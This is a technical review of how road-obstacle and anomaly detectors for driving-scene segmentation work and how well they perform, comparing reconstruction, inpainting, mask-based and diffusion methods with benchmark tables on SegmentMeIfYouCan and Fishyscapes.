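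SynBoost's FPR95 on Lost & Found was about 40% on the public images and 15.8% on the hidden ones, although both come from the same recordings. A single FPR95 value from a hundred images is therefore a poor guide to the false-alarm rate elsewhere. SynBoost's average precision is also no longer exceptional, since *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation*, a 2026 detector paper, reports 69.5% on the public Lost & Found images.

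### How much of the work does the reconstruction do?

In SynBoost and the detectors from Lis's group, a trained network produces most of the score, and the resynthesised image is only one of its inputs. The network might do nearly as well without that image, because it could learn to check directly from the photograph and label map whether an area labelled "road" looks like road.

Lis and colleagues tested this by training versions of the discrepancy network without the resynthesised image or without the label map. They also trained all the versions on the real obstacles in the training part of Lost and Found, to see how well the network could do with ideal examples. The table shows the AUROC on whole Lost and Found images:

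| Inputs besides the photograph | Trained on swapped labels | Trained on real obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Label map and resynthesised image | 82% | 94% |
| Label map only | 79% | 93% |
| Resynthesised image only | 76% | 96% |

Removing the resynthesised image lowered performance by only three percentage points, while replacing the swapped labels with real obstacles raised it by 12, so the training examples mattered far more than the reconstruction. The 12-point gain is probably too high, because 26 of the 35 kinds of object in the test set also appear in the training set. The reconstruction helped more on the road area alone, where the full version reached 93% and the version without the resynthesised image reached 83%.

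Xia and colleagues ran a similar test on a related task, in which a trained network must find the pixels that a segmentation network mislabelled on Cityscapes. They report AUPR with the errors as the positive class. Adding the synthetic image raised AUPR from 52.2% to 55.5% for one segmentation network and from 48.8% to 50.0% for another, but it also slightly increased the FPR95. They suspect that the generator rendered some correctly labelled areas badly.

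When testing SynBoost, Di Biase and colleagues removed the void regions and the uncertainty maps but never the resynthesised image, so we can't tell how much that image contributes to the 43.2%. Training on void regions can't explain the whole result by itself. Blum and colleagues trained a segmentation network with "void" as an additional class, and its average precision on the hidden Lost & Found images was 10.3%. But that network was also less accurate at ordinary segmentation, so comparing the two results doesn't isolate the effect of resynthesis. Retraining SynBoost with a blank image in place of the resynthesised one, and without the perceptual difference, would isolate that effect.

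*Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* (2024) attributes the need for a trained comparison to the GAN, which can generate an image but doesn't calculate how probable a given image is. The anomaly score therefore has to come from somewhere else. The paper adds that training the comparison requires stand-ins for outliers, such as swapped labels or void regions. SynthCP shows that a fixed comparison is possible, but it needed its confidence filter to limit false alarms.

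Lis and colleagues also used reconstruction to detect adversarial attacks, which are changes to an image that a person wouldn't notice but that make the segmentation network mislabel the whole scene. The image generated from those labels looks nothing like the photograph, so a simple comparison was enough to detect the attack. The group measured only the distance between simple edge features of the two images and fitted a threshold-like classifier to it. AUROC was between 90% and 100% in all the tests. A crate on the road is harder to detect this way because nearly every label is right, and the one small error must be distinguished from many harmless differences between the images.

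### Speed and false alarms

SynBoost needed 1,514 milliseconds per image on an NVIDIA 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 21 metres in that time. The large segmentation network took 1,256 of those milliseconds, and generating and comparing the images took the other 258.

Di Biase and colleagues also built a lighter version that took 175 milliseconds in total, during which a car at the same speed travels about 2.4 metres. On the public Lost & Found images, its average precision was 36.0%, compared with 55.1% for the full version, and its FPR95 was 46.4%. With this error rate, the lighter version isn't ready for a car, although they describe it as ready for use in autonomous machines.

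Newer hardware shortens the delay but doesn't reduce running time relative to segmentation alone. On an RTX 3090, Jung and colleagues measured 61 milliseconds for their segmentation network alone and 147 for SynthCP. MaxLogit adds almost nothing to the segmentation time. In July 2026, *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* still described resynthesis methods as computationally demanding and less suitable for real-time use.

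False alarms are the larger problem. Lis and colleagues concede that theirs would be distracting in a real vehicle, and Haldimann and colleagues name them as the main cause of their poor results. SynBoost produces fewer, but still far too many. Its FPR95 on the hidden Lost & Found images is 15.8%. Only about 0.3% of the pixels are anomalous, so at that rate it wrongly flags more than 50 pixels for every anomalous pixel it detects.

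SynBoost still misses some small objects, some objects that blend in with the background and some objects in scenes that don't look like ordinary city streets. Low resolution is probably one reason it misses small objects. The comparison network works on images of 512 by 256 pixels, a quarter of the original width and height, so a 40-by-40-pixel obstacle shrinks to 10 by 10.

*Anomalies by Synthesis* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to edit the photograph itself, removing whatever doesn't fit the model's training data and leaving the rest unchanged. The detector then compares the two versions using features from vision-language models, which relate images to text. If the editing works as intended, a red car stays red and far fewer harmless differences remain. But the paper is about off-road driving, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on a crowded city street.

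## Does it help to reconstruct only the road?

Obstacles are much easier to find when a detector has to judge only the road. A model that can reconstruct a whole city may also reconstruct a motorcycle it has never seen. Roads vary far less, so a model of the road can be simple enough to reconstruct everything else poorly. The narrower task is also more practical, because a driver mainly needs to know whether anything is in the way. *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation* (Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka, 2020) cites a government count of about 340,000 obstacles on Japanese roads in 2018, almost 1,000 a day.

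A model that reconstructs only the road also flags cars and pedestrians, because they aren't road either. The detector therefore needs a separate way to locate the road, usually a segmentation network. If that network leaves an obstacle out of the area it labels as road, the detector may never check it.

### How much comes from the easier task

Ohgushi and colleagues compared AUROC on Lost and Found for the whole image (apart from the recording car itself) and for the road alone:

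| Detector | Whole image | Road only |
|---|---|---|
| Small network trained on road patches | 74% | 86% |
| Resynthesis from labels (Lis and colleagues) | 82% | 93% |
| Their own detector, before it uses the road | 81% | 95% |

Both columns use the same detectors, so the gains of 11 to 14 percentage points come entirely from ignoring everything outside the road. The effect on false alarms can be even larger. On the hidden Fishyscapes images, *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* reports an FPR95 of 6.0% for the resynthesis detector on the road alone. The detector's FPR95 on whole images was 48.1%. A road detector's scores are therefore comparable only with other road-only scores.

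### Small networks trained on road patches

The small network in the table goes back to Creusot and Munawar's *Real-Time Small Obstacle Detection on Highways Using Compressive RBM Road Reconstruction* (2015). They wanted to find small objects at highway speed, which they considered beyond existing radar and laser sensors. They used a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a network with one layer of visible units for the pixels and one layer of hidden units. It encodes a small patch of road in the hidden units and rebuilds the patch from them. The anomaly score is the difference between the original patch and the rebuilt one.

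Lis and colleagues rebuilt the detector and trained their version on Cityscapes roads. In their example, it marked only the edges of obstacles. The flat side of a box is probably as easy to encode as asphalt. This could explain the version's high false positive rates in *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (Vojir, Sipka and colleagues, 2021). To catch 95% of obstacle pixels on the road area of Lost and Found, it had to flag 85.3% of the obstacle-free pixels too (FPR95). On Road Anomaly, where many roads look unlike those in Cityscapes, FPR95 was 91.3%.

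The RBM has no information about where the road is. It scores every patch, and Ohgushi and colleagues point out that it therefore also flags vehicles, signs and buildings. A car using the RBM would need a separate road mask.

Lane markings are a problem even when only the road is reconstructed, because they are normal but look unlike asphalt. Munawar and Creusot, in *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection*, tried to solve this by predicting the central 15 by 15 pixels of a patch from the surrounding 50 by 50. They trained a more complex Boltzmann machine on 100,000 patches from images of empty roads. It can take the pattern for the centre from the current frame or from a similar patch in an earlier frame. They acknowledge that with the first option, if an obstacle fills much of the centre, the network encodes it and paints it back in.

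The network reproduced lane markings, so they no longer caused alarms, but it still flagged words painted on the road. It also found a dummy obstacle that the researchers had added to a video, within a region they had marked out for the search. They give no detection rate.

### Weighting the whole scene by the road

Ohgushi and colleagues' detector is closer to resynthesis than to the RBM because it rebuilds the whole scene. Its encoder is a segmentation network, and its generator draws the image from the layer just before the class probabilities rather than from a finished label map. This improves the images but may also preserve some details of an unknown object. Each pixel's anomaly score is the difference between features of the original and rebuilt images, multiplied by the entropy of the class probabilities.

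The road enters only afterwards. The software divides the image into small regions of similar pixels and gives region i the score

Lᵢ = αᵢ · Σⱼ nⱼ pⱼ exp(−rᵢⱼ² / 2w²)

Here αᵢ is region i's mean anomaly score. For every region j, nⱼ is its number of pixels, pⱼ its mean probability of being road and rᵢⱼ its distance from region i. The constant w is the median distance between regions. A region keeps a high score only if many nearby pixels are likely to be road.

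The weighting raised AUROC on the whole image from 81% to 96% but left it at 95% on the road, so it only removed false alarms off the road. It also keeps an obstacle from disappearing when the segmentation network labels it "building", because the road around it still counts.

The same weighting can hide obstacles beside the road. In one image, a warning sign attached to an emergency truck at the roadside had a high anomaly score until the weighting suppressed it.

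On 200 highway images with real and synthetic obstacles, Ohgushi and colleagues' detector reached an F1 score of 0.45. A segmentation network reached only 0.20 after training directly on the 300 images with obstacles that they had used to choose their detector's threshold. An F1 of 0.45 still means many misses, many false alarms or both.

### Erasing the obstacle

*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, from the same laboratory as the 2019 resynthesis detector, avoids encoding the obstacle at all. It removes a piece of road and lets an inpainting network fill the gap from the surroundings:

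1. A segmentation network marks the road.
2. The software takes a square of 400 by 400 pixels and erases the road in its central 200 by 200 pixels.
3. An inpainting network, trained on ordinary photographs of places, fills the gap.
4. The window moves on by 60 pixels, so that at least one window is likely to cover a small obstacle completely. The software averages the overlapping results, giving more weight to windows centred near the pixel.
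5. A discrepancy network compares the result with the photograph.

To train the discrepancy network, the group cut people, vehicles, traffic lights and signs out of Cityscapes images and pasted them onto the road as small obstacles. They tested it on Fishyscapes and on Road Obstacles, a new dataset with more varied surfaces. With its own road mask, the detector had an average precision of 84.7% on the daylight images of Road Obstacles, compared with 34.5% for resynthesis from labels.

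The inpainting contributed little to this. The discrepancy network still reached 81.9% when the group retrained it with two copies of the photograph and no inpainted image. A plain pixel difference between the photograph and the inpainted image reached 15.3%. Most of the performance thus comes from a network that has learned what pasted objects on a road look like.

Obstacles wider than the window are also a problem, because the inpainting network can redraw an obstacle if part of it remains visible. Vojir and colleagues criticise the fixed window for this reason. As a car approaches an obstacle, the network might therefore erase it from a distance but redraw it up close. The group planned to adapt the window size to perspective.

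The road mask consists of everything the segmentation network labels "road" or "sidewalk", plus any region they completely enclose. The mask therefore includes an obstacle in the middle of the road, but not one that touches the mask's edge. In one image, the segmentation network labeled an obstacle beside a vehicle's shadow as background, so the detector never examined it.

On the hidden Fishyscapes images, FPR95 was 1.0% with a hand-labelled road mask and 99.1% with the predicted one, because the predicted mask missed some obstacles. The detector multiplies its score by the mask, so every obstacle pixel outside the mask scores zero. If more than 5% of obstacle pixels fall outside it, no useful threshold can detect the 95% that FPR95 requires.

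The paper's answer is that the car remains safe because it drives only where the mask shows road. This holds if the route planner uses the same mask and keeps the car out of the mask's gaps. A planner that smooths the road's outline, or takes it from a map, could steer the car into the obstacle.

### Training a network to reconstruct everything else badly

Ordinary autoencoders have no loss that makes them fail on unfamiliar objects. Vojir and colleagues added one in JSR-Net. They attached a decoder to a finished segmentation network and passed the features through a bottleneck of only four numbers per location. Leaving out a small tolerance, the reconstruction loss is

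L_R = mean over road of (1 − SSIM) + mean over everything else of SSIM

SSIM measures the structural similarity of small image windows and is 1 for a perfect copy. A network that copies the whole image therefore has a loss of 0 + 1 = 1. Copying the whole image no longer minimizes the loss, because a network that reproduces the road perfectly and nothing else has a loss near 0.

"Everything else" still can't include real unknown objects. The group therefore placed random polygons on the road during training, filled with a plain colour or with pieces of the surroundings. A small additional network combines the reconstruction error with the segmentation network's raw outputs and classifies each pixel as road or anomaly. The table shows results averaged over four sets of images, with only the road counted:

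| Version | Average precision | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation output alone | 31.9% | 71.5% |
| Reconstruction error alone | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| Both, trained without L_R | 79.1% | 4.9% |
| Full JSR-Net | 82.9% | 5.1% |
| Full JSR-Net without the polygons | 60.9% | 11.5% |

Reconstruction error alone works much better here than the segmentation output alone. But requiring the decoder to reconstruct the road adds less than four points to the combined detector, while the polygons add 22. In Ohgushi's detector, removing the comparison with the reconstructed image lowered AUROC by only two points. In all three designs, most of the performance comes from segmentation outputs or artificial obstacles.

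JSR-Net needs no road mask to run, but it labels everything that isn't road as an anomaly, including buildings and cars. The tests don't show this because they score only the area that people had outlined as road. For a video demonstration in *Image-Consistent Detection of Road Anomalies as Unpredictable Patches*, Vojíř and Matas (2023) had to estimate the road, which they did by treating everything between the leftmost and rightmost road pixels in each image row as road. This keeps an obstacle in the middle of the lane, but can still lose one at the edge. It would also include a traffic island, or a parked car with road visible on both sides.

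A gap in the predicted road can indicate an obstacle. Gaps alone are a poor detector, with an average precision of 13.4% on Road Obstacles, but *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* shows that they can work with a second check and no reconstruction. Its method fills in the road's outline, cuts out each gap and uses CLIP, a model that relates images to text, to compare the contents with descriptions of the 19 known classes. If none fits well, the gap counts as an obstacle. On the public Lost & Found images of Fishyscapes, this raised an existing detector's average precision from 17.2% to 67.4%. The check can't find an obstacle that the segmentation network labels "road", because such an obstacle leaves no gap.

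### New surfaces, markings and weather

Even "road" can be too broad a class. JSR-Net's average precision fell from 84.0% on Road Obstacles to 28.3% on images from the newer RoadObstacle21, and its FPR95 rose from 0.4% to 52.1%. Vojíř and Matas attribute this to the small bottleneck, which can't represent asphalt, gravel and cobblestones at once. Average precision on the newer images was still only 24.0% after adding all the training images from BDD100K, which show more varied roads. Whole-scene autoencoders have a similar problem because they must reconstruct many normal classes. Smaller obstacles in the newer images may also explain part of the drop.

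One remedy is to compare each location with the road in the same image. Vojíř and Matas first trained an encoder to separate the codes of road from those of everything else, while allowing different road surfaces to have different codes. They then added each location's distance from the average code of the road in the current image. Adding this distance raised average precision on the newer images from 36.4% to 68.8%. It should also help on a surface that was missing from training, as long as the segmentation network recognises enough of it as road. Inpainting has the same advantage, because it takes the texture from the surrounding road. In the erasing method, generating the road from labels instead of inpainting it lowered average precision on Road Obstacles from 84.7% to 69.9%.

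Vojir and colleagues report that JSR-Net still raised false alarms on lane markings and long cracks, and that dirty windows made its results worse. Shadows can also make part of a lane marking look anomalous. Vojíř and Matas therefore erase each suspicious area and check whether an inpainting network can redraw it from its surroundings, as it often can with a lane marking. Adding this check to seven existing detectors lowered the average FPR95 of six and left the seventh unchanged. A single oil stain or patch of repaired asphalt would probably still cause an alarm, because nothing around it shows what it should look like.

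In 55 images taken during snowfall, the erasing method's average precision fell from 84.7% to 55.3%, and its FPR95 rose from 2.3% to 10.8%. Snowflakes can look like obstacles, and a drop on the lens can hide part of the road. The other detectors did worse, and the outlier head's average precision fell from 70.8% in daylight to 0.7%.

Blurring the images and adding noise during training improved the erasing method on rough roads in daylight, but both made it worse in snow. *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* concludes that no single solution covers every change of conditions. Wet patches should cause similar problems, since a puddle reflects the sky and doesn't look like the surrounding asphalt or a dry road from the training data.

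### What a road detector can't find

Obstacles that look like the road are hard to detect with any of these methods. Munawar and Creusot call it an obvious limitation that their system will miss anything resembling a common road feature, such as a lane marking. The inpainting method would have a similar problem with a grey metal plate, because the filled-in road would look much like the plate. It is unclear how often this happens, but researchers could find out by grouping the obstacles in Road Obstacles by their contrast with the road and reporting a detection rate for each group.

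These detectors ignore objects beside the road by design. This is reasonable for a rubbish bin on the pavement, but not for a deer on the verge that is about to cross, because they would pick it up only once it stepped onto the road. A road detector also can't replace the monitor that Habib and colleagues wanted, which has to recognise when the whole scene is unlike the training data. It could warn of a crate in the lane, but not of an unfamiliar kind of junction where the road is clear.

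## How do reconstruction methods compare with other detectors now?

On street images, detectors that don't use reconstruction now perform much better than those that do. On one half of the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, the best reconstruction method tested in 2021 had an AUPR of 56%, while the best current detectors exceed 96%. But not all of the gap is due to reconstruction, because the newer detectors also have better segmentation networks, far more pretraining and often train on examples of unfamiliar objects.

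### The SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark

Chan and colleagues collected the 100 images of RoadAnomaly21 from the web. The images come from around the world and show 26 types of anomaly, such as animals and unusual vehicles. An object counts as an anomaly only if it fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes, and it can appear anywhere in the image. The other half of the benchmark, RoadObstacle21, has 327 images from Switzerland and Germany with 31 types of object, including stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. All of these objects lie on the road, and the evaluation covers only the road.

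Developers can download the test images but not the labels. They send their detector's output to a server, which calculates the scores. This stops them from tuning a detector on the labels, though they can still look at the images. The developers of the road-inpainting detector had a further advantage, because 105 of the obstacle images came from a dataset they had made.

The pixel measures are AUPR and FPR95. Random guessing would give an AUPR of about 14% on RoadAnomaly21 but only 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

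The benchmark also counts detected objects regardless of their size. It treats each connected region of anomalous pixels as one object k and compares it with K, all the predicted regions that overlap it:

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K| / |(k ∪ K) without A|

Here A contains the pixels of other anomalies. Suppose two sheep cover 1,000 pixels each, and a detector marks both of them, plus 20 pixels in between, as a single region. The ordinary overlap for each sheep would be 1,000/2,020, or about 50%. Removing the other sheep's pixels from the denominator raises it to 1,000/1,020, or about 98%. The higher score is reasonable because the detector has found both sheep, and a driver doesn't need to know where one ends and the other begins.

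### Scores on the hidden labels

The table starts with two baselines that use a segmentation network's class probabilities. One flags pixels whose highest probability is low, and ODIN does the same after rescaling the logits and slightly altering the image. The next four rows are reconstruction methods from the previous two sections. "Maximised entropy" is a segmentation network retrained to be uncertain about objects from another dataset. DOoD uses a diffusion model, and the other detectors don't rebuild the image. Chan and colleagues report the scores from 2021 except JSR-Net's, which *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* lists along with those of DOoD and both versions of RbA. Mu, Chen and Xu (2026), in *LARAD*, report the rest.

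| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 AUPR | RoadAnomaly21 FPR95 | RoadObstacle21 AUPR | RoadObstacle21 FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| ODIN | 33.1% | 71.7% | 21.2% | 15.4% |
| Resynthesis from labels | 52.3% | 25.9% | 37.2% | 4.7% |
| Road inpainting | – | – | 52.6% | 47.1% |
| JSR-Net | 33.6% | 43.9% | 28.1% | 28.9% |
| SynBoost | 56.4% | 61.9% | 70.3% | 3.1% |
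| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| RbA, no outlier data (2023) | 86.1% | 15.9% | 87.9% | 3.3% |
| RbA, with outlier data (2023) | 94.5% | 4.6% | 95.1% | 0.1% |
| DOoD (2024) | 90.8% | 8.4% | 64.3% | 2.6% |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| OoDDINO (2025) | 85.6% | 7.7% | 94.5% | 0.05% |
| UEM (2025) | 95.6% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 0.1% |
| PixOOD (2026) | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
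| LARAD (2026) | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

In 2021, reconstruction methods were the best detectors that didn't use outlier data. On RoadAnomaly21, resynthesis had an AUPR of 52.3%, compared with 37.5% for the best other detector in this group. On RoadObstacle21, both resynthesis and road inpainting beat ODIN, the strongest of the others. Among detectors that did use outlier data, the reconstruction-based SynBoost was almost 30 percentage points behind maximised entropy on RoadAnomaly21 and 15 points behind on RoadObstacle21.

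Current false-positive rates on the road are very low. When SynBoost is set to detect 95% of obstacle pixels, it also flags 3.1% of normal road pixels. Because obstacles are so rare, that is about 11 false positives for every obstacle pixel it detects. LARAD's rate is 0.07%, or about one false positive for every four obstacle pixels detected.

No detector is best on every benchmark. PixOOD, which comes from the group behind JSR-Net, does poorly on RoadAnomaly21 but has an average precision of 93.6% on Fishyscapes' public Lost & Found images. LARAD reaches 77.8% on the same images. Mu and colleagues attribute LARAD's lower result to its reliance on scene layout, which helps little in detecting tiny, isolated obstacles.

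Scores from other tests can look comparable but measure something different. JSR-Net's average precision is 94.4% on the older Road Anomaly images, probably because its developers evaluated only the road, while RoadAnomaly21 evaluates the whole scene. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* reports an AUPR of about 93% for its own detector on both halves of SegmentMeIfYouCan, but labels these as validation results, and the benchmark's public validation sets have only 10 and 30 images. In the same comparison, SynBoost scores 68.8% and 81.4%, which is 11 to 12 points higher than on the hidden labels.

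### Counting objects instead of pixels

The object counts change the ranking of the 2021 detectors. The table uses Chan and colleagues' results at a 50% threshold, so an object counts as detected only if its sIoU exceeds 50%. A predicted region counts as false if no more than half of it is anomalous.

| Detector | Anomalies found (of 262) | False regions per image | Obstacles found (of 388) | False regions per image |
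|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 11% | 7.1 | 16% | 4.6 |
| Resynthesis from labels | 42% | 12.3 | 14% | 2.4 |
| Road inpainting | – | – | 66% | 1.8 |
| SynBoost | 32% | 11.1 | 52% | 1.1 |
| Maximised entropy | 56% | 4.2 | 54% | 0.5 |

Road inpainting found more obstacles than any other detector, but its FPR95 of 47.1% is among the worst. The FPR95 is probably this high because the road mask leaves out more than 5% of the obstacle pixels, as it did on Fishyscapes.

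Resynthesis found slightly fewer obstacles than the simplest baseline, even though its AUPR was more than twice as high. It often gave obstacle pixels high scores without outlining the obstacle accurately enough for it to count as found.

These counts somewhat overstate every detector's performance. The benchmark sets each detector's threshold to the value that works best on the test labels, which a car would not have. It also deletes predicted regions below a size limit based on the smallest real objects in the test.

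### How the leading detectors work

Older segmentation networks must distribute a total probability of one among the known classes at every pixel. Mask2Former, which many current detectors use, works differently. It proposes about 100 masks, each with its own class probabilities. For pixel i, let m_q(i) be the probability that mask q covers the pixel, and c_q(k) the probability that this mask shows class k. The support for class k is

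P_k(i) = Σ_q c_q(k) · m_q(i)

and a simple anomaly score is

s(i) = 1 − max P_k(i)

Suppose a crate lies on the road. The road mask covers the asphalt with probability 0.99 but the crate with only 0.10, and no other mask covers the crate. If the network is certain that the mask shows road, the asphalt scores 0.01 and the crate 0.90. The network can leave a pixel unassigned, which an older network can't do. The score still misses a crate that the road mask covers with high probability.

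RbA, short for "rejected by all", uses this idea to flag regions that match no known class. Maskomaly applies it to an already trained Mask2Former, without retraining or outlier data, and reaches an AUPR of 93.4% on RoadAnomaly21. But *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* notes that Maskomaly also uses four masks that were known to respond to anomalies. Finding those masks presumably required images with anomalies.

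Outlier exposure gives the network examples of unfamiliar objects during training. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a common version, in which objects cut from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, are resized and pasted at random places in Cityscapes images. The network then learns to separate them from the known classes. Outlier data raised RbA's AUPR by about 8 points on RoadAnomaly21 and 7 points on RoadObstacle21, and reduced its FPR95 on RoadObstacle21 from 3.3% to 0.1%. Outlier data doesn't guarantee good results, however. PEBAL, a 2022 detector that also used it, scored 49.1% on RoadAnomaly21 and only 5.0% on RoadObstacle21.

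Mu and colleagues argue that a network trained on pasted COCO objects learns to detect foreign textures, so it may miss a rubbish bin or traffic cone in the lane. They therefore moved objects from the background of Cityscapes images onto the road, which gave them over 6,000 training images. The inpainting detector's developers had trained their comparison network in a similar way. On the older Road Anomaly images, LARAD's average precision was 89.4% with pasted COCO objects alone, 92.1% with a second set of road anomalies, and 94.1% with the moved objects as well. Mu and colleagues also show LARAD raising false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains. SegmentMeIfYouCan excludes background mountains from scoring, so false alarms on them would not lower a detector's score there.

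A third group of detectors builds on models that other teams pretrained on very large image collections. LARAD's image encoder starts from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model. *OoDDINO* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) starts from Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around objects that match a text description. It combines these boxes with another detector's pixel scores, using a low threshold inside each box, which can capture the whole object, and a higher one outside, which suppresses false alarms.

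Vision-language models may also help, but the published gains are hard to judge. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* adds such a model to Mask2Anomaly, a mask-based detector, and reports that average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found rose from 46.0% to 69.5%. But *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* lists Mask2Anomaly alone at 69.4% on the same public images. If that is the right baseline, the gain is only 0.1 percentage points. The two papers may have used different versions of Mask2Anomaly.

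The problem is much further from solved for laser scanners, which measure distances. *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) combined a laser-scanner detector with images from eight cameras and tested it on real road hazards. Adding the cameras and adapting the detector to the new data raised average precision from 27.5% to 35.7% and reduced the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) from 34.9% to 10.6%. But only 87,499 of the 194 million laser points in the test belonged to anomalies, so at 95% recall the improved detector still flags about 10,500 normal points per scan to catch about 42 anomalous ones.

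### What is unequal in the comparison

RbA without outlier data still beats SynBoost by 30 points on RoadAnomaly21, so outlier data can't explain most of the gap. Papers also differ on which detectors use such data. Chan and colleagues list SynBoost as needing it, since SynBoost trains on the unlabelled "void" regions of Cityscapes, while *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation* lists SynBoost as not using it.

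A bigger problem for the comparison is that the reconstruction methods in the table use segmentation networks from 2021 or earlier, while the newer detectors use Mask2Former or large pretrained encoders. A fair test would compare RbA with a version of SynBoost that uses a current segmentation network and generator and is trained on the same outliers. None of the comparisons described here does this. Reconstruction would probably improve with these upgrades, because resynthesis depends on accurate labels. But the simple scores would improve too, and earlier tests found that the rebuilt image contributed little once a trained network did the comparing.

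Plain autoencoders and GANomaly are missing from Chan and colleagues' comparison. They need no labels, which saves a lot of work. Outlining everything in the 2,975 Cityscapes training images takes about 4,500 hours, at an hour and a half per image, and every other detector in the table benefits from such labelling. The closest evidence comes from StreetHazards, where an autoencoder did far worse than MaxLogit. MaxLogit is itself far behind current detectors, with an average precision of 18.8% on the public Fishyscapes Lost & Found images, compared with 75.0% for the best version of the road-aware detector.

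Pretraining also makes it unclear whether the "unknown" objects are new to the detector. RoadAnomaly21 shows many animals, and COCO's labelled categories include sheep, cows and horses. A detector that learned from pasted COCO sheep has not found something new when it flags a sheep on a road. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet. RoadAnomaly21's images also come from the web, so some of them could be in CLIP's training data.

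This may be an advantage for a carmaker, since a car should detect a cow by any available means. It matters more for predicting how a detector will handle an object that appears in no training collection. Researchers could test this by sorting the benchmark's anomalies into those that belong to a COCO category and those that don't, and reporting how many of each a detector finds. A large difference would mean the detector mostly recognises familiar outliers. Large web collections are harder to check because they probably contain almost any object a researcher can photograph.

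### Do diffusion models escape the copying problem?

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs as image generators, and they might also improve reconstruction-based detection. They are trained to remove noise, so a detector can add noise to a new image, use the model to remove it, and measure how much the result differs from the original. If the noise hides an unfamiliar object, the model should replace that object with something normal.

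Reconstruction error often fails to separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) found that diffusion models can reconstruct unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, or better. They compared several detectors, including DDPM-OOD, which uses reconstruction error. With faces as the normal images, DDPM-OOD had an AUROC of 99.2% on house numbers. With CIFAR-10 as the normal images, its AUROC was 61.8% on the similar photographs of CIFAR-100. With those two datasets reversed, it was 46.2%, which is worse than guessing.

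Part of the explanation resembles join blindness, the tendency of an autoencoder to accept mixtures of normal classes. Suppose every normal example is either −1 or +1, and the anomaly is 0. Heavy noise hides which value an example started from, so the reconstruction with the smallest average error is 0, halfway between the two normal values. The anomaly then has an error near 0, and every normal example an error near 1. With little noise, the anomaly has the larger error, because the model moves a slightly noisy 0 towards −1 or +1 and leaves normal examples almost unchanged.

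Javid and colleagues prove that this reversal also happens in a more general version of the example. They also show that, even with a perfect model, an unfamiliar image can have a smaller error because it is easier to clean up. The same weakness made some autoencoders score foggy images as normal.

Their detector, DUO, adds a second score. It changes the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how much the model's internal features change. In the example above, the model could still move an input near 0 toward either −1 or +1, so a small change has a large effect. Together, the two scores raised the average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets to 89.7%, compared with 81.7% for DDPM-OOD. On CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, AUROC rose to 87.6%, but it was still only 65.7% with the two datasets reversed. None of these tests used street scenes.

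DOoD does use street scenes. *Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Detection on Road Scenes and Beyond* presents it as the first diffusion-based detector for semantic segmentation. DOoD doesn't rebuild the photograph, because street images are large and varied, which makes them hard for a diffusion model. It works on the internal features of a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, where each list of numbers describes one small square of the image:

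1. DOoD takes the features x₀ of one square and adds random noise ε.
2. A small network predicts the noise from the result. The prediction is ε̂.
3. The score measures how far the direction of the prediction is from that of the real noise.
4. DOoD repeats this at 25 low noise levels and adds up the scores, giving more weight to higher levels.
5. It averages the total with an uncertainty score from the segmentation network.

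For one noise level, the score is

s = −(ε̂ · ε) / (‖ε̂‖ ‖ε‖)

A perfect prediction gives −1, and a prediction unrelated to the noise gives about 0. This is close to reconstruction, because predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean features. If the noisy features are a · x₀ + σ · ε, subtracting the predicted noise and dividing by a gives a reconstruction x̂₀ with the error

x̂₀ − x₀ = (σ / a) · (ε − ε̂)

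The copying problem appeared here too. A U-Net, the usual network for diffusion models, could use neighbouring squares to clean up the unfamiliar features of an unknown object, so it often gave high scores to the object's edge but low scores to its interior. Replacing it with a network that receives only one square at a time raised average precision from 67.3% to 84.7% on Road Anomaly and from 25.9% to 31.5% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found.

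Full reconstruction was also sensitive to the noise level. Its average precision on Road Anomaly was 52.5% at the lowest level and 84.6% at the best one, but finding the best level requires labelled anomalies. DOoD's direction score performed best at the lowest level, where it reached 86.7%. It was therefore only slightly better than well-tuned reconstruction, but much easier to use without labelled anomalies.

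DOoD's results on RoadAnomaly21 are excellent for a detector without outlier data, but much of this performance comes from the segmentation features. An earlier detector from the same group, cDNP, measures how far such features are from their nearest neighbours in the training data, without generating anything. Its AUPR was 88.9% on RoadAnomaly21, compared with DOoD's 90.8%, and 72.7% on RoadObstacle21, where DOoD reached only 64.3%. DOoD has trouble with small obstacles because each of its scores covers a whole square of the image. On the pasted objects of Fishyscapes Static, DOoD's average precision was 79.3%, well above cDNP's 63.1%.

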